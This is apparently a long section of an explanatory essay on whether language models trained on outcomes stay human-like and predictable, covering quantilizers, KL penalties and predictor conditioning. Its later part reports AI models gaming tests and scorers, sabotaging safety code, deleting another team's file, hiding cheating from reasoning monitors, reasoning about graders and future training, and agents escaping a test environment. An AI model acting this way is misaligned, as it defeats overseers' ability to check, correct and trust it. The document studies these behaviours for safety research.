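The AI systems behind these results combine pretraining, reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and, in many cases, tools. The laboratories rarely publish comparisons that separate the effects of each. OpenAI did test how often its models solved the Erdős problem with different amounts of computing power, which helps measure the effect of longer reasoning. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, OpenAI would also have to test the base model on the same problem with the same computing power and tools. Anthropic's statement that nobody helped its model find the 3-SAT algorithm rules out human hints during the run, but leaves open which tasks the model had been trained on beforehand.

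If the base model never produced the Erdős proof even in a fair comparison, Byrnes's objection would apply, and nobody could tell whether reinforcement learning had taught the later model new ideas or only made it reliable enough to finish a long argument.

Pretraining probably supplied most of the mathematics. The Erdős proof uses theorems from the literature, and Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT cites 92 works. Pretraining alone is less likely to have taught the models to search for so long. Mathematicians publish their finished proofs and leave out most of their failed attempts, so human text contains few examples of someone spending millions of words trying approaches, finding mistakes and starting again. Reinforcement learning rewards this kind of search whenever it ends in a correct answer. This is an inference from the content of the training data, and a laboratory could test it by running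 its base models on the same problems.

Search can also produce new results without changing a model's weights. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model proposes computer programs and tries to improve those selected by an automatic score. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work.

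Outsiders may be unable to tell how much of a result came from people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for moving fluids. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster were then working on a rival proof. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and the company denied all the allegations. A proof checker can confirm that such a proof is correct, but only records of the model's training data, prompts and searches could show where its ideas came from.

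## Safety arguments from imitation: their assumptions and the effect of learning from outcomes

The source of a model's ideas matters for safety as well as for credit. Several arguments for trusting language models depend, in different ways, on the models having learned from people.

The simplest safety argument is that a system that copies people can do only what people can do. It assumes that everything the model knows was already known by someone. The chess models that outplayed the people they learned from show that this assumption can fail even without learning from outcomes. Pure imitation may still keep a model much closer to human ability than AlphaGo Zero was after self-play, but it doesn't rule out abilities that no person has.

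People also write and act for human reasons, so a model that learned to act by predicting them may have picked up something like their motives, including ordinary scruples. This argument could hold for a model that knows more than any person, wherever it got its facts, as long as it learned from people how to choose its actions.

A more cautious argument is that a model will rarely cause a catastrophe if it acts much as people would, because people rarely cause one. This argument requires no assumptions about the model's goals. Researchers have turned it into theorems, which assume that we can describe what people would do, even in situations that nobody has written about.

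### Choosing among the things people would do

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. It gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If the system always picks the action that scores best, it will cause a crash whenever doing so makes the most money. Taylor proposed a quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution. This distribution gives the probability that a trusted person would take each possible action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, then keeps actions from the top of the ranking down until their combined probability reaches a chosen fraction, q. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

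*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact formula. Apart from ties at the cut-off, every action that the quantilizer keeps has its base probability P(x) divided by q, and every other action has probability zero. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(x) is the harm that action x does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x) c(x)

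The sum is the expected harm when a person acts. If that harm is one in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The limit holds for any goal used to rank the actions, even a malicious one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected each one. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. For a language model, the obvious source is pretraining on human text.

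The protection also limits ability. With q at 0.01, a quantilizer performs about as well as the best of a hundred human attempts. That is better than most individuals, but it will rarely produce something that nobody would have done. In Byrnes's example of a problem with 20 difficult steps, the base model had a 10⁻²⁰ chance of solving it. A quantilizer would need a q of around 10⁻²⁰ to solve the problem reliably, and the limit on expected harm would then rise from one in ten thousand to 10¹⁴, which gives no protection. Twenty choices in a row with q at 0.1 have the same effect, because the factors multiply. Losing the protection may not matter for a proof, since few proofs can cause harm, but it matters a great deal for a plan that someone will carry out.

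### An imitator that asks for help

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that is already accurate. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a system that has to learn this distribution while acting in a world that never resets, so one early mistake could change everything that follows.

Their imitator keeps a set of hypotheses about how the demonstrator, the person it copies, behaves. It updates their probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. For each decision, it gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any hypothesis that remains reasonably likely. When these hypotheses disagree, the lowest values add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator hands the choice to the demonstrator.

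In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses. At one point, the likely hypotheses put the probability of a certain recommendation between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator made it with probability 0.11. Over 20 runs, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, most of which needed no recommendation.

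Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that, with high probability, the imitator asks for help less and less often, and that an event stays unlikely if it would have been very unlikely with the person in charge throughout. The guarantee is loose. The limit on the event's probability falls only with a power of a logarithm, so the event must become vastly rarer with the person in charge before the limit falls much. The proof also assumes that one of the hypotheses describes the person exactly, and they accept that this is often unrealistic.

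Even if all the assumptions hold, the imitator only becomes more like its demonstrator. It has no way to do better, so developers who want superhuman ability have to add something else.

### Why a penalty for departing from people can fail

Developers often add reinforcement learning with a penalty. They choose a reference policy, a human-like distribution of actions that usually comes from the pretrained model, and train the new model to maximise

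average reward − β × D(new model ‖ reference policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the pretraining loss, and β sets how much departures cost. The result of perfect training is known exactly. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the best model gives each action x a probability proportional to

reference probability of x × exp(reward of x / β)

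Suppose that people would take some action one time in a million, and that a flaw in the reward makes it score 1 higher than the alternatives, which all score the same. At β = 0.1, the action's weight is 10⁻⁶ × e¹⁰ ≈ 0.022, compared with about 1 for all the alternatives together, so its probability is about 2 per cent. At β = 0.05, its weight is 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰ ≈ 485, so its probability is 99.8 per cent.

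The change is so abrupt because the penalty for always taking the action is β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which is more than the extra reward. At β = 0.05 it is 0.69, which is less than the extra reward, so exploiting the flaw is worthwhile. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 could not raise the action's probability above one in ten thousand, however large the reward. But developers using a penalty can choose a safe β only if they know how large the errors in the reward might be.

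This calculation assumes that the reference policy matches what people would do. In practice the policy is a learned prediction of their behavior, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the penalty much less reliable. If people would never take a certain action, a predictor can't be certain of that from a limited record, so it gives the action a small probability. A new model that took the action equally rarely would match the predictor perfectly, yet its divergence from the people would be infinite.

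They proved a stronger result for an ideal predictor that assigns higher probability to simpler hypotheses. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is a rival hypothesis that people behave exactly that way until some unprecedented event, such as the model's first chance to email the White House, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit everything that has happened so far. The predictor assigns the rival a lower probability only because it takes longer to state, and each extra bit halves that probability. If the addition took 20 bits (a real one would probably take more), the rival would be about a million times less likely. A model could then switch to pure reward-seeking after the event for a single penalty of about 13.9β, and continuing would add almost nothing to the penalty.

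More training data hardly helps, because observations of ordinary situations can't distinguish hypotheses that disagree only about new ones. This is the same problem as with the two worlds that would produce the same text, except that here the data don't settle what people themselves would do. As data accumulates, the simplest new events occur and stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. They point out that self-driving cars still encounter unfamiliar road conditions even after training on enormous datasets.

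Real language models aren't ideal predictors, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The open model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. Instead of fixing β, they gave each conversation a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence left room for more replies. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned a higher probability to silence, so staying silent added little divergence.

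A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the reference policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The teacher with this budget also often fell silent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who stays silent while a student talks about not wanting to be a bother. If they are right, the model had moved further from human behaviour than the budget suggested. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations above those of the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time, and above those of the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time.

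The experiment used one small task and a model that is now old, and silence is not a catastrophic outcome. It also didn't test the claim that the strategies with the highest rewards tend to be simple. But it does show that a budget that looks strict can still allow odd behaviour. A budget of 20 nats over a 256-token conversation is less than 0.1 nats per token, and the teacher did not return to normal in longer conversations with the same total budget.

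As a remedy, they suggest using the imitator that asks for help as the reference policy. If its likely hypotheses include the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A penalty for departing from the imitator is then at least as strict as a penalty for departing from the demonstrator. They summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The system would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and nobody knows how to build a practical version for large models. They also expect it to be less capable than unrestricted training could make it.

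### Asking a predictor for work that no person could write

Another approach avoids rewards and gets useful work from a predictor by choosing what it predicts. Evan Hubinger and his co-workers analysed this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Conditioning a predictor means giving it some information, such as the start of a document, and having it predict what is likely to follow. If it predicts that a careful human scientist wrote the document, it will continue as that scientist would, and the user has some idea of the author's motives.

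The difficulty comes when the user asks for something that no human author is likely to have written. Suppose that a predictor thinks one scientific document in 10,000 comes from a superhuman AI system. For an ordinary good paper, suppose that a human author would produce it with a probability of 1 in 10 and the AI system with a probability of 1 in 2. The odds that the AI system wrote it are

(0.0001 × 0.5) / (0.9999 × 0.1) ≈ 1 to 2,000

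Now suppose that the document solves a problem so hard that a human author would manage it only once in a million times. The odds become

(0.0001 × 0.5) / (0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 50 to 1

The predictor will therefore continue the document as it predicts a superhuman AI system would. It is still only predicting text, but we can no longer infer much about the author it is imitating from the people in its training data. If it predicts that such systems deceive their readers, it may write something deceptive.

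*Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that, in general, asking a predictor for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. Even so, conditioning on a good outcome can work much better than simply hoping for one if the predictor assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 probably increase the risk, because a machine is a plausible source of a brilliant new result for a predictor trained on reports of those proofs. A cautious user would ask for work that capable people could have done with more time.

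### Characters learned from text

Conditioning treats the model as a predictor of many possible authors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a similar view of finished chatbots, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A character drawn from human text is more likely to say this than a system trained only to be accurate about itself.

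If this view is right, human-like motives could survive a lot of further training, because that training mostly selects among characters people have already written. The view also fits the case of the model that learned nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved in other ways as if it came from that century. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about AI systems partly in terms of human psychology and adding stories about admirable AI characters to the training data.

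But human text also contains swindlers and fanatics, and a little training may be enough to select such a character. Suppose a pretrained model would act as a deceitful character one time in a thousand in some setting. Ten bits of evidence in that character's favour multiply its odds by 1,024, which makes it about as likely as all the others together. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so ten results could in principle be enough if a deceitful character passed where an honest one failed. Reinforcement learning could therefore change a model's character even if Byrnes is right that it supplies only a tiny share of the model's information.

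*The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a forum post, recommends teaching models to behave well through examples rather than reinforcement learning. The post describes reinforcement learning as a contest in which the learner benefits from any mistake its rater makes, whereas prediction involves no such contest. If 1 per cent of the examples show bad behaviour, a capable model should behave badly about 1 per cent of the time, without searching for new ways to do so. Several copies of the model could then check one another.

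If three copies each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, a majority will fail at once only 0.03 per cent of the time. But copies of one model are likely to fail in the same situations, so the real benefit would be smaller. The post also limits its claim to situations like those in the training data. In other situations, the training examples may not determine what good behaviour is, although more capable models generally cope better with unfamiliar situations. A model that makes discoveries will often be in unfamiliar situations, for instance when it finds a technique whose dangers nobody has considered.

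### Whether imitation can teach a model to keep learning

Steven Byrnes doubts that imitation can take a model very far into unfamiliar subjects. In discussion of his February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he imagines a student, Joe, spending a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he was before and after that month, but can't imitate how his understanding changed during it, at least not well enough to build a field that doesn't exist yet.

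Byrnes's reasoning is clearest for game-playing programs. A network like a language model could be trained to predict such a program's moves as the program improves over a million rounds of reinforcement learning. When training ends, the network's weights stop changing. To keep improving as the program would, the network would have to reproduce millions of further changes to the program's weights in its own temporary calculations. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but claims that no practical network can.

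Critics replied that a language model can write notes and read them later, which lets its reasoning run far longer than one pass through the network. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which a model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed and then given a linear algebra textbook. Each new term depends on other new terms, and the model would have to make sense of them all again for every token it writes. A human student would slowly get used to the ideas, but the model's weights would stay the same. He predicted it couldn't develop the subject any further. One critic thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own way of reading.

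Byrnes said that nobody had run this experiment. Historical models make something like it possible. Talkie wrote a few very simple Python programs, which suggests that a model can learn a little of a new notation without any change to its weights, but that is far from mastering a new field. Giving a larger historical model a modern textbook would be a much better test. The AI proofs of 2026 don't settle the question either, because Byrnes agrees that models can do a great deal with concepts they learned in training.

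A developer could also let the model's weights change, for example by training it repeatedly on the best of its own notes. Byrnes objects that the model would then no longer be learning by imitation alone. This objection is weak as a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, because a lasting ability to learn would be just as useful whatever its source. But it is a good point about safety, since anyone who trusted the model because it learned from people now also has to know how it chooses which notes to learn from.

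### Where motives come from when a model learns from results

The essay is mainly about that choice. An AI system that founds companies or invents new sciences needs a way to find actions that work, because random actions would almost never succeed. Byrnes thinks there are only two realistic ways. The system may copy what skilled people do, in which case it probably copies some of their decency too, or it may search for actions that achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism. He argues that such a search is ruthless by default. For example, a system penalized for lying may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning not to lie, because only the lies that somebody noticed lowered its score.

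Byrnes concludes that superintelligence will be dangerous whether or not it comes from language models. If language models keep relying mainly on imitation, they will never get far enough beyond human knowledge to become superintelligent, and developers will turn to another kind of AI. If they do get that far, it will be because they learned from results. He imagines sealing millions of models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and then looking for new sciences. If the models kept whatever new ideas seemed right, errors would build up, so they would have to select ideas based on what worked. Over time, the influence of the original human text would fade.

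Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they built all of their science by learning from results and are not, on the whole, ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to evolved social instincts, which nobody knows how to build into an AI system. One commenter suggested that models might acquire something similar by imitation and then learn from results as a decent person would. Another thought that regular character training, meaning further training on examples of good conduct, would more likely than not preserve a model's values.

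Byrnes replied that character training depends on human text. If everyone who had ever written "I'm going to be honest" had gone on to lie, training a model to say this would teach it to lie. The training works because the model has learned from people that such words usually go with honest behaviour, and he expects this connection to weaken as the model's weights move away from their original state. This is a good argument against assuming that character training will always work, but it doesn't show that the connection has to weaken. A model could learn a great deal of new chemistry without changing what it associates with honesty. Whether the connection weakens probably depends on what the model is rewarded for while it learns.

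The risk also depends on the kind of result a system learns from. Byrnes is happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design chips, where pursuing only the score can do little harm. His argument is stronger for a system that runs a business for years, since no score is likely to include everything its owners and the public care about. His argument is also about future systems, because he thinks today's models get nearly all their abilities from imitation.

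*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, considers how a model's values might change if it kept learning after its release. A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but has less control over what a model learns from its work after release. The post compares such a model to people whose pay depends on billable hours and who become less honest about how they spend their time. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

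A model's values could also change without a bad reward. A model that detected a conflict between helpfulness and honesty might rank one above the other and store that ranking for later use. It might also replace many ordinary moral rules with one simple principle, as some philosophers do, and follow it to conclusions that most people would reject. If many copies of the model shared a memory, one copy's conclusion could spread to the rest.

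The post mainly recommends limiting how far a model can move from the version that developers tested, and storing what it learns as readable text where possible. It also suggests a small amount of character training every day. Developers would have to choose which version to use as the reference policy. If they compared each day's model only with the previous day's, and no action could more than double in probability overnight, a one-in-a-million action could become almost certain in 20 days, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Comparing each day's model with the original would prevent this, but would also penalise the model for acting on anything useful it had learned since.

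## Measurements of predictability: whether models trained on outcomes still behave and reason in human ways

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol was one that few people would have considered. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's account of the project, puts the chance of a player choosing it at 1 in 10,000. That estimate came from the network trained to predict human moves. A quantilizer that used this network as its base distribution, with q = 0.01, could have played the move at most one time in a hundred. AlphaGo had also learned from games against itself and chose moves to win, so it played the move and won the game.

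One improbable move is weaker evidence of inhuman play than it sounds. Suppose that a typical position offers 100 legal moves that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. A person then plays one of them 1 per cent of the time. Over 100 turns, the chance of at least one such move is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Lee also played such an unlikely move in the fourth game. Google DeepMind rates that move, the 78th, at 1 in 10,000 too, and it helped him win. A better sign that AlphaGo had moved beyond human play is that it would choose such moves whenever it calculated that they were best. Spectators who knew this could reasonably predict that AlphaGo would win, but their knowledge of human players gave them little help in predicting how it would do so.

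Researchers can measure whether people can foresee what a language model will do. Because language models, unlike AlphaGo, can write out their reasoning before they act, researchers can also measure whether people can follow that reasoning. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by explaining an unexpected plan in clear English.

Many tests compare a model with people, because anyone who expects a model to act like a person uses what they know about people to predict it. Safety arguments based on imitation rely on the same expectation. But a machine, such as a pocket calculator, can be predictable without resembling a person.

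### Answers that match people's

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame each of several people deserves for an accident. Each model answered every question ten times. For each experiment, the researchers calculated R², the square of the correlation between the models' average answers and people's.

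The best models averaged 0.59 on experiments that used only text. The researchers estimated how well people would match other people by repeatedly splitting the human participants into two halves and comparing them, which gave 0.93. The gap was wider for experiments with video, where the best model scored 0.43 and people scored 0.92.

R² measures whether a model's answers rise and fall with people's, so it can be high even when the answers differ in other ways. If people rate the blame in three cases at 20, 50 and 80 out of 100 and a model rates it at 40, 55 and 70, R² is 1, although the model assigns twice as much blame as people do in the first case. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers, and again found that the models were further from people than people were from one another.

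The researchers argue that greater skill at the tasks does not explain why models differ from people. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 73 per cent of the time and people 79 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The more accurate Gemini was relative to people, the better its answers matched theirs, with a correlation of 0.72.

This is weak evidence about models that exceed people, because there were only 11 experiments and Gemini's average accuracy was below the human average. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.93. A model that is less accurate than people will tend to match them better as it improves, because it stops making mistakes that they don't make. Once it is more accurate than they are, further improvement means giving right answers where they give wrong ones, which makes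 it match them less.

The study also found that, among models with published weights, larger ones matched people better. After the researchers accounted for size, newer models matched people no worse on text and slightly better on video. Developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning since 2025, so if it were quickly making models less human-like, newer models of a given size should probably have done worse. But improvements in pretraining could have hidden such an effect, and the study did not compare any model before and after reinforcement learning.

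### Similar results by different steps

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, examined both how well people and models did on tasks and how they carried them out. They gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and collected 50 runs from each of three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, the participant repeatedly draws from four decks of cards and learns which decks pay. The output is the score, and the process includes whether the participant stays with a deck after a win and how much they explore before settling on one.

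On 13 tasks, the models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers trained a classifier on each task to tell people from models, and measured its success by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen model. Guessing gives 0.5. On these 13 tasks, classifiers given only the results averaged 0.55, while those given the process averaged 0.88.

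The low figure is almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose these tasks because the scores matched. The high figure is the real finding, though it may partly reflect how the models took the tests. They received screenshots and sent commands that other software turned into clicks, whereas people watched a screen and used their hands. The tasks also lasted less than a minute each, and most of the researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, which has an interest in such differences.

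A model's behavior may be easy to predict even when it differs enough from human behavior to identify the model. If models always clicked pictures from left to right, a classifier could pick them out because they were more regular than people. The result matters more for anyone who assumes that a model with human-level scores will also make human mistakes when the task changes.

The process was more human in a model trained on human choices. On three of the tasks, Rmus and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained further on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. The average gap between Centaur and people was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the three ordinary models. This fits the idea that imitation keeps a model close to people, but Centaur also started from a different base model, so its extra training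 may not explain the whole difference.

### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking is a clearer case of unwanted behavior, such as when a developer asks a model to fix a program and it changes the program's tests instead.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied what else changes when a model learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, which the training had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials.

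After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent. Another remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, eliminated most of the wider misconduct, although the model still learned to cheat. The persona selection model offers a plausible explanation. In human text, someone who breaks the rules is more likely to be dishonest in other ways than someone who exploits a loophole with permission. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning changed the model's character through associations the model had learned from human text.

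The researchers had taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks where cheating would work, so the study shows that cheating can spread into wider misconduct, but not how often this happens in normal training. OpenAI researchers later ran some of the same tests on an early version of o3 that had gone through reinforcement learning but no safety training, and found no misaligned answers. That model had rarely succeeded in cheating during reinforcement learning, so the two results are compatible.

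Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often finished models cheat. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give these rates for eight of the 20 models:

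| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A user could predict fairly safely that GPT-6.2 Astra would not cheat on a similar task, but a prediction about Grok 4.7 would be about as reliable as random guessing. A low average rate of cheating doesn't rule out serious surprises. InternetUA also reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test.

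### Why these rates do not isolate reinforcement learning

The table does not measure how much reinforcement learning each model received, because the models also differ in size, pretraining text, safety training and how carefully their developers closed loopholes in the training tasks. The three Google models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, and the tracker does not include their base models for comparison.

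Reinforcement learning can also push the rate of cheating in either direction. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that cheat, R_c the average score of those attempts and R_h the average score of honest ones. In a simple model of training, each kind of attempt grows more common in proportion to how far its score exceeds the overall average, which gives

change in p ∝ p × (1 − p) × (R_c − R_h)

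Suppose honest attempts at a problem pass the check 30 per cent of the time. If cheating always passes, the last term is +0.7 and cheating spreads. If the check catches 80 per cent of cheating attempts, so that only 20 per cent pass, the term is −0.1 and cheating becomes rarer. On a problem too hard for the model to solve honestly, R_h is zero, so cheating spreads even under this stricter check. A developer could therefore train a model for a long time and end up with one that cheats habitually or one that is very honest, depending on the tasks and the checks.

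Measuring these pressures during training would be more informative than comparing finished models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for studying which pressures make a trait more common in training, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

How often agents cheat also depends on the testing situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44 per cent for those with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent for the rest.

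The models had the same training in every condition, so training can't explain the differences. We would also expect a system that learned to continue text in the style of what came before to copy a teammate. Part of what looks like a product of reinforcement learning may therefore be imitation of a bad example. But the effect lasted even when there was no teammates' work to copy. On a new problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record.

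### Why people expected to be able to read a model's reasoning

A text-only model learns to reason in writing from explanations that people wrote for other people. It needs to write down the steps of a long problem because it can't do all the work in one pass through the network. Since its training never depended on whether its own answers were right, it had no opportunity to develop a notation useful only to itself.

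Even so, readable reasoning may not reveal how the model reached its answer. Human text includes answer sheets and confident conclusions without the reasoning behind them, so a model can learn to reach some answers in a single forward pass and then write a plausible explanation. A reader who relied on that explanation could mispredict what the model would do next.

Rewarding outcomes gives us less reason to expect a model to reason in clear language. Training reinforces odd abbreviations and useless detours when they appear in a successful attempt. The score doesn't favour plain English over shorthand that reaches the right answer equally often, and shorthand that works slightly better will gradually spread. A penalty for departing from the reference policy slows this down, but developers who want large gains in ability have a reason to keep the penalty small.

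Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several laboratories and institutes, described readable reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as an opportunity for safety that might not last. They warned that more training on outcomes, or new designs in which models reason without words, could make reasoning harder to read. They recommended that developers measure readability and consider it when deciding how to train a model. They argued that these changes might happen but reported no new experiments.

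In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained an OpenAI reasoning model on programming tasks and had another model, GPT-4o, look for cheating. GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of the two most common kinds of cheat when it could read the reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. The model often stated in plain English that it was going to cheat, so reinforcement learning on outcomes had not made its reasoning unreadable at that point.

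When the researchers also lowered the score for thoughts about cheating, the model's reasoning became less informative. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer showed it. The greatest loss of information in this experiment therefore came from grading the reasoning itself, which a developer can choose not to do.

These percentages also affect how to read statistics on cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts cheating with an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a model cheated in 10 per cent of runs and the monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating, the reported rate would be 9.5 per cent. If the reasoning stopped being informative and the monitor caught only 60 per cent, the reported rate would fall to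 6 per cent, although the model's behaviour had not changed.

### One model at several points in training

The best evidence from 2026 on how reinforcement learning changes reasoning comes from saved versions of o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya compared versions from different points in one stretch of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. Comparing versions of one model avoids most of the problems of comparing products from different companies.

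The researchers looked for metagaming, defined as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model was given, much as a student might wonder what the examiner wants. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that it might be in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training had included no tasks of that kind. That share stayed at zero on ability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a test where the length of the reasoning barely changed.

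The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or observing it. Early in training, these words were rare and more often referred to something within the scenario. The researchers noticed the change only after extensive manual reading. A reader who knew only the words' dictionary meanings could misunderstand some of the sentences.

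The model's behaviour changed less consistently than its reasoning, which became stranger during reinforcement learning. In one test, the model answers a survey in private and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers, which it may have reason to falsify. The rate of misaligned actions on this test fluctuated but ended close to where it began. Across many of the alignment tests, the rate either rose or stayed about as high. The researchers could not tell from the written reasoning why the model took some of those actions. The study covers only part of one model's training and does not include the base model, so it can't show how much had changed earlier. The company says that more recent training runs have also produced more metagaming.

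Humans think about graders too, and the model could have learned the idea from text about exams and inspections. It came to apply the idea more often, and training on outcomes is a likely reason, because correctly guessing what a check rewards helps a model pass it.

### The GLM-5.3 report

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from Apollo Research, describes a related pattern in a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. While reading transcripts of standard behaviour tests, the researchers noticed that the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect later training. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a bad action could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely in future. The researchers had not tried to produce such reasoning, and it appeared in tests that mentioned neither training nor future models.

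In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seemed to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. A conscientious employee might likewise avoid one shortcut for fear of making it a habit. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep those goals, behaving well only while training could change it.

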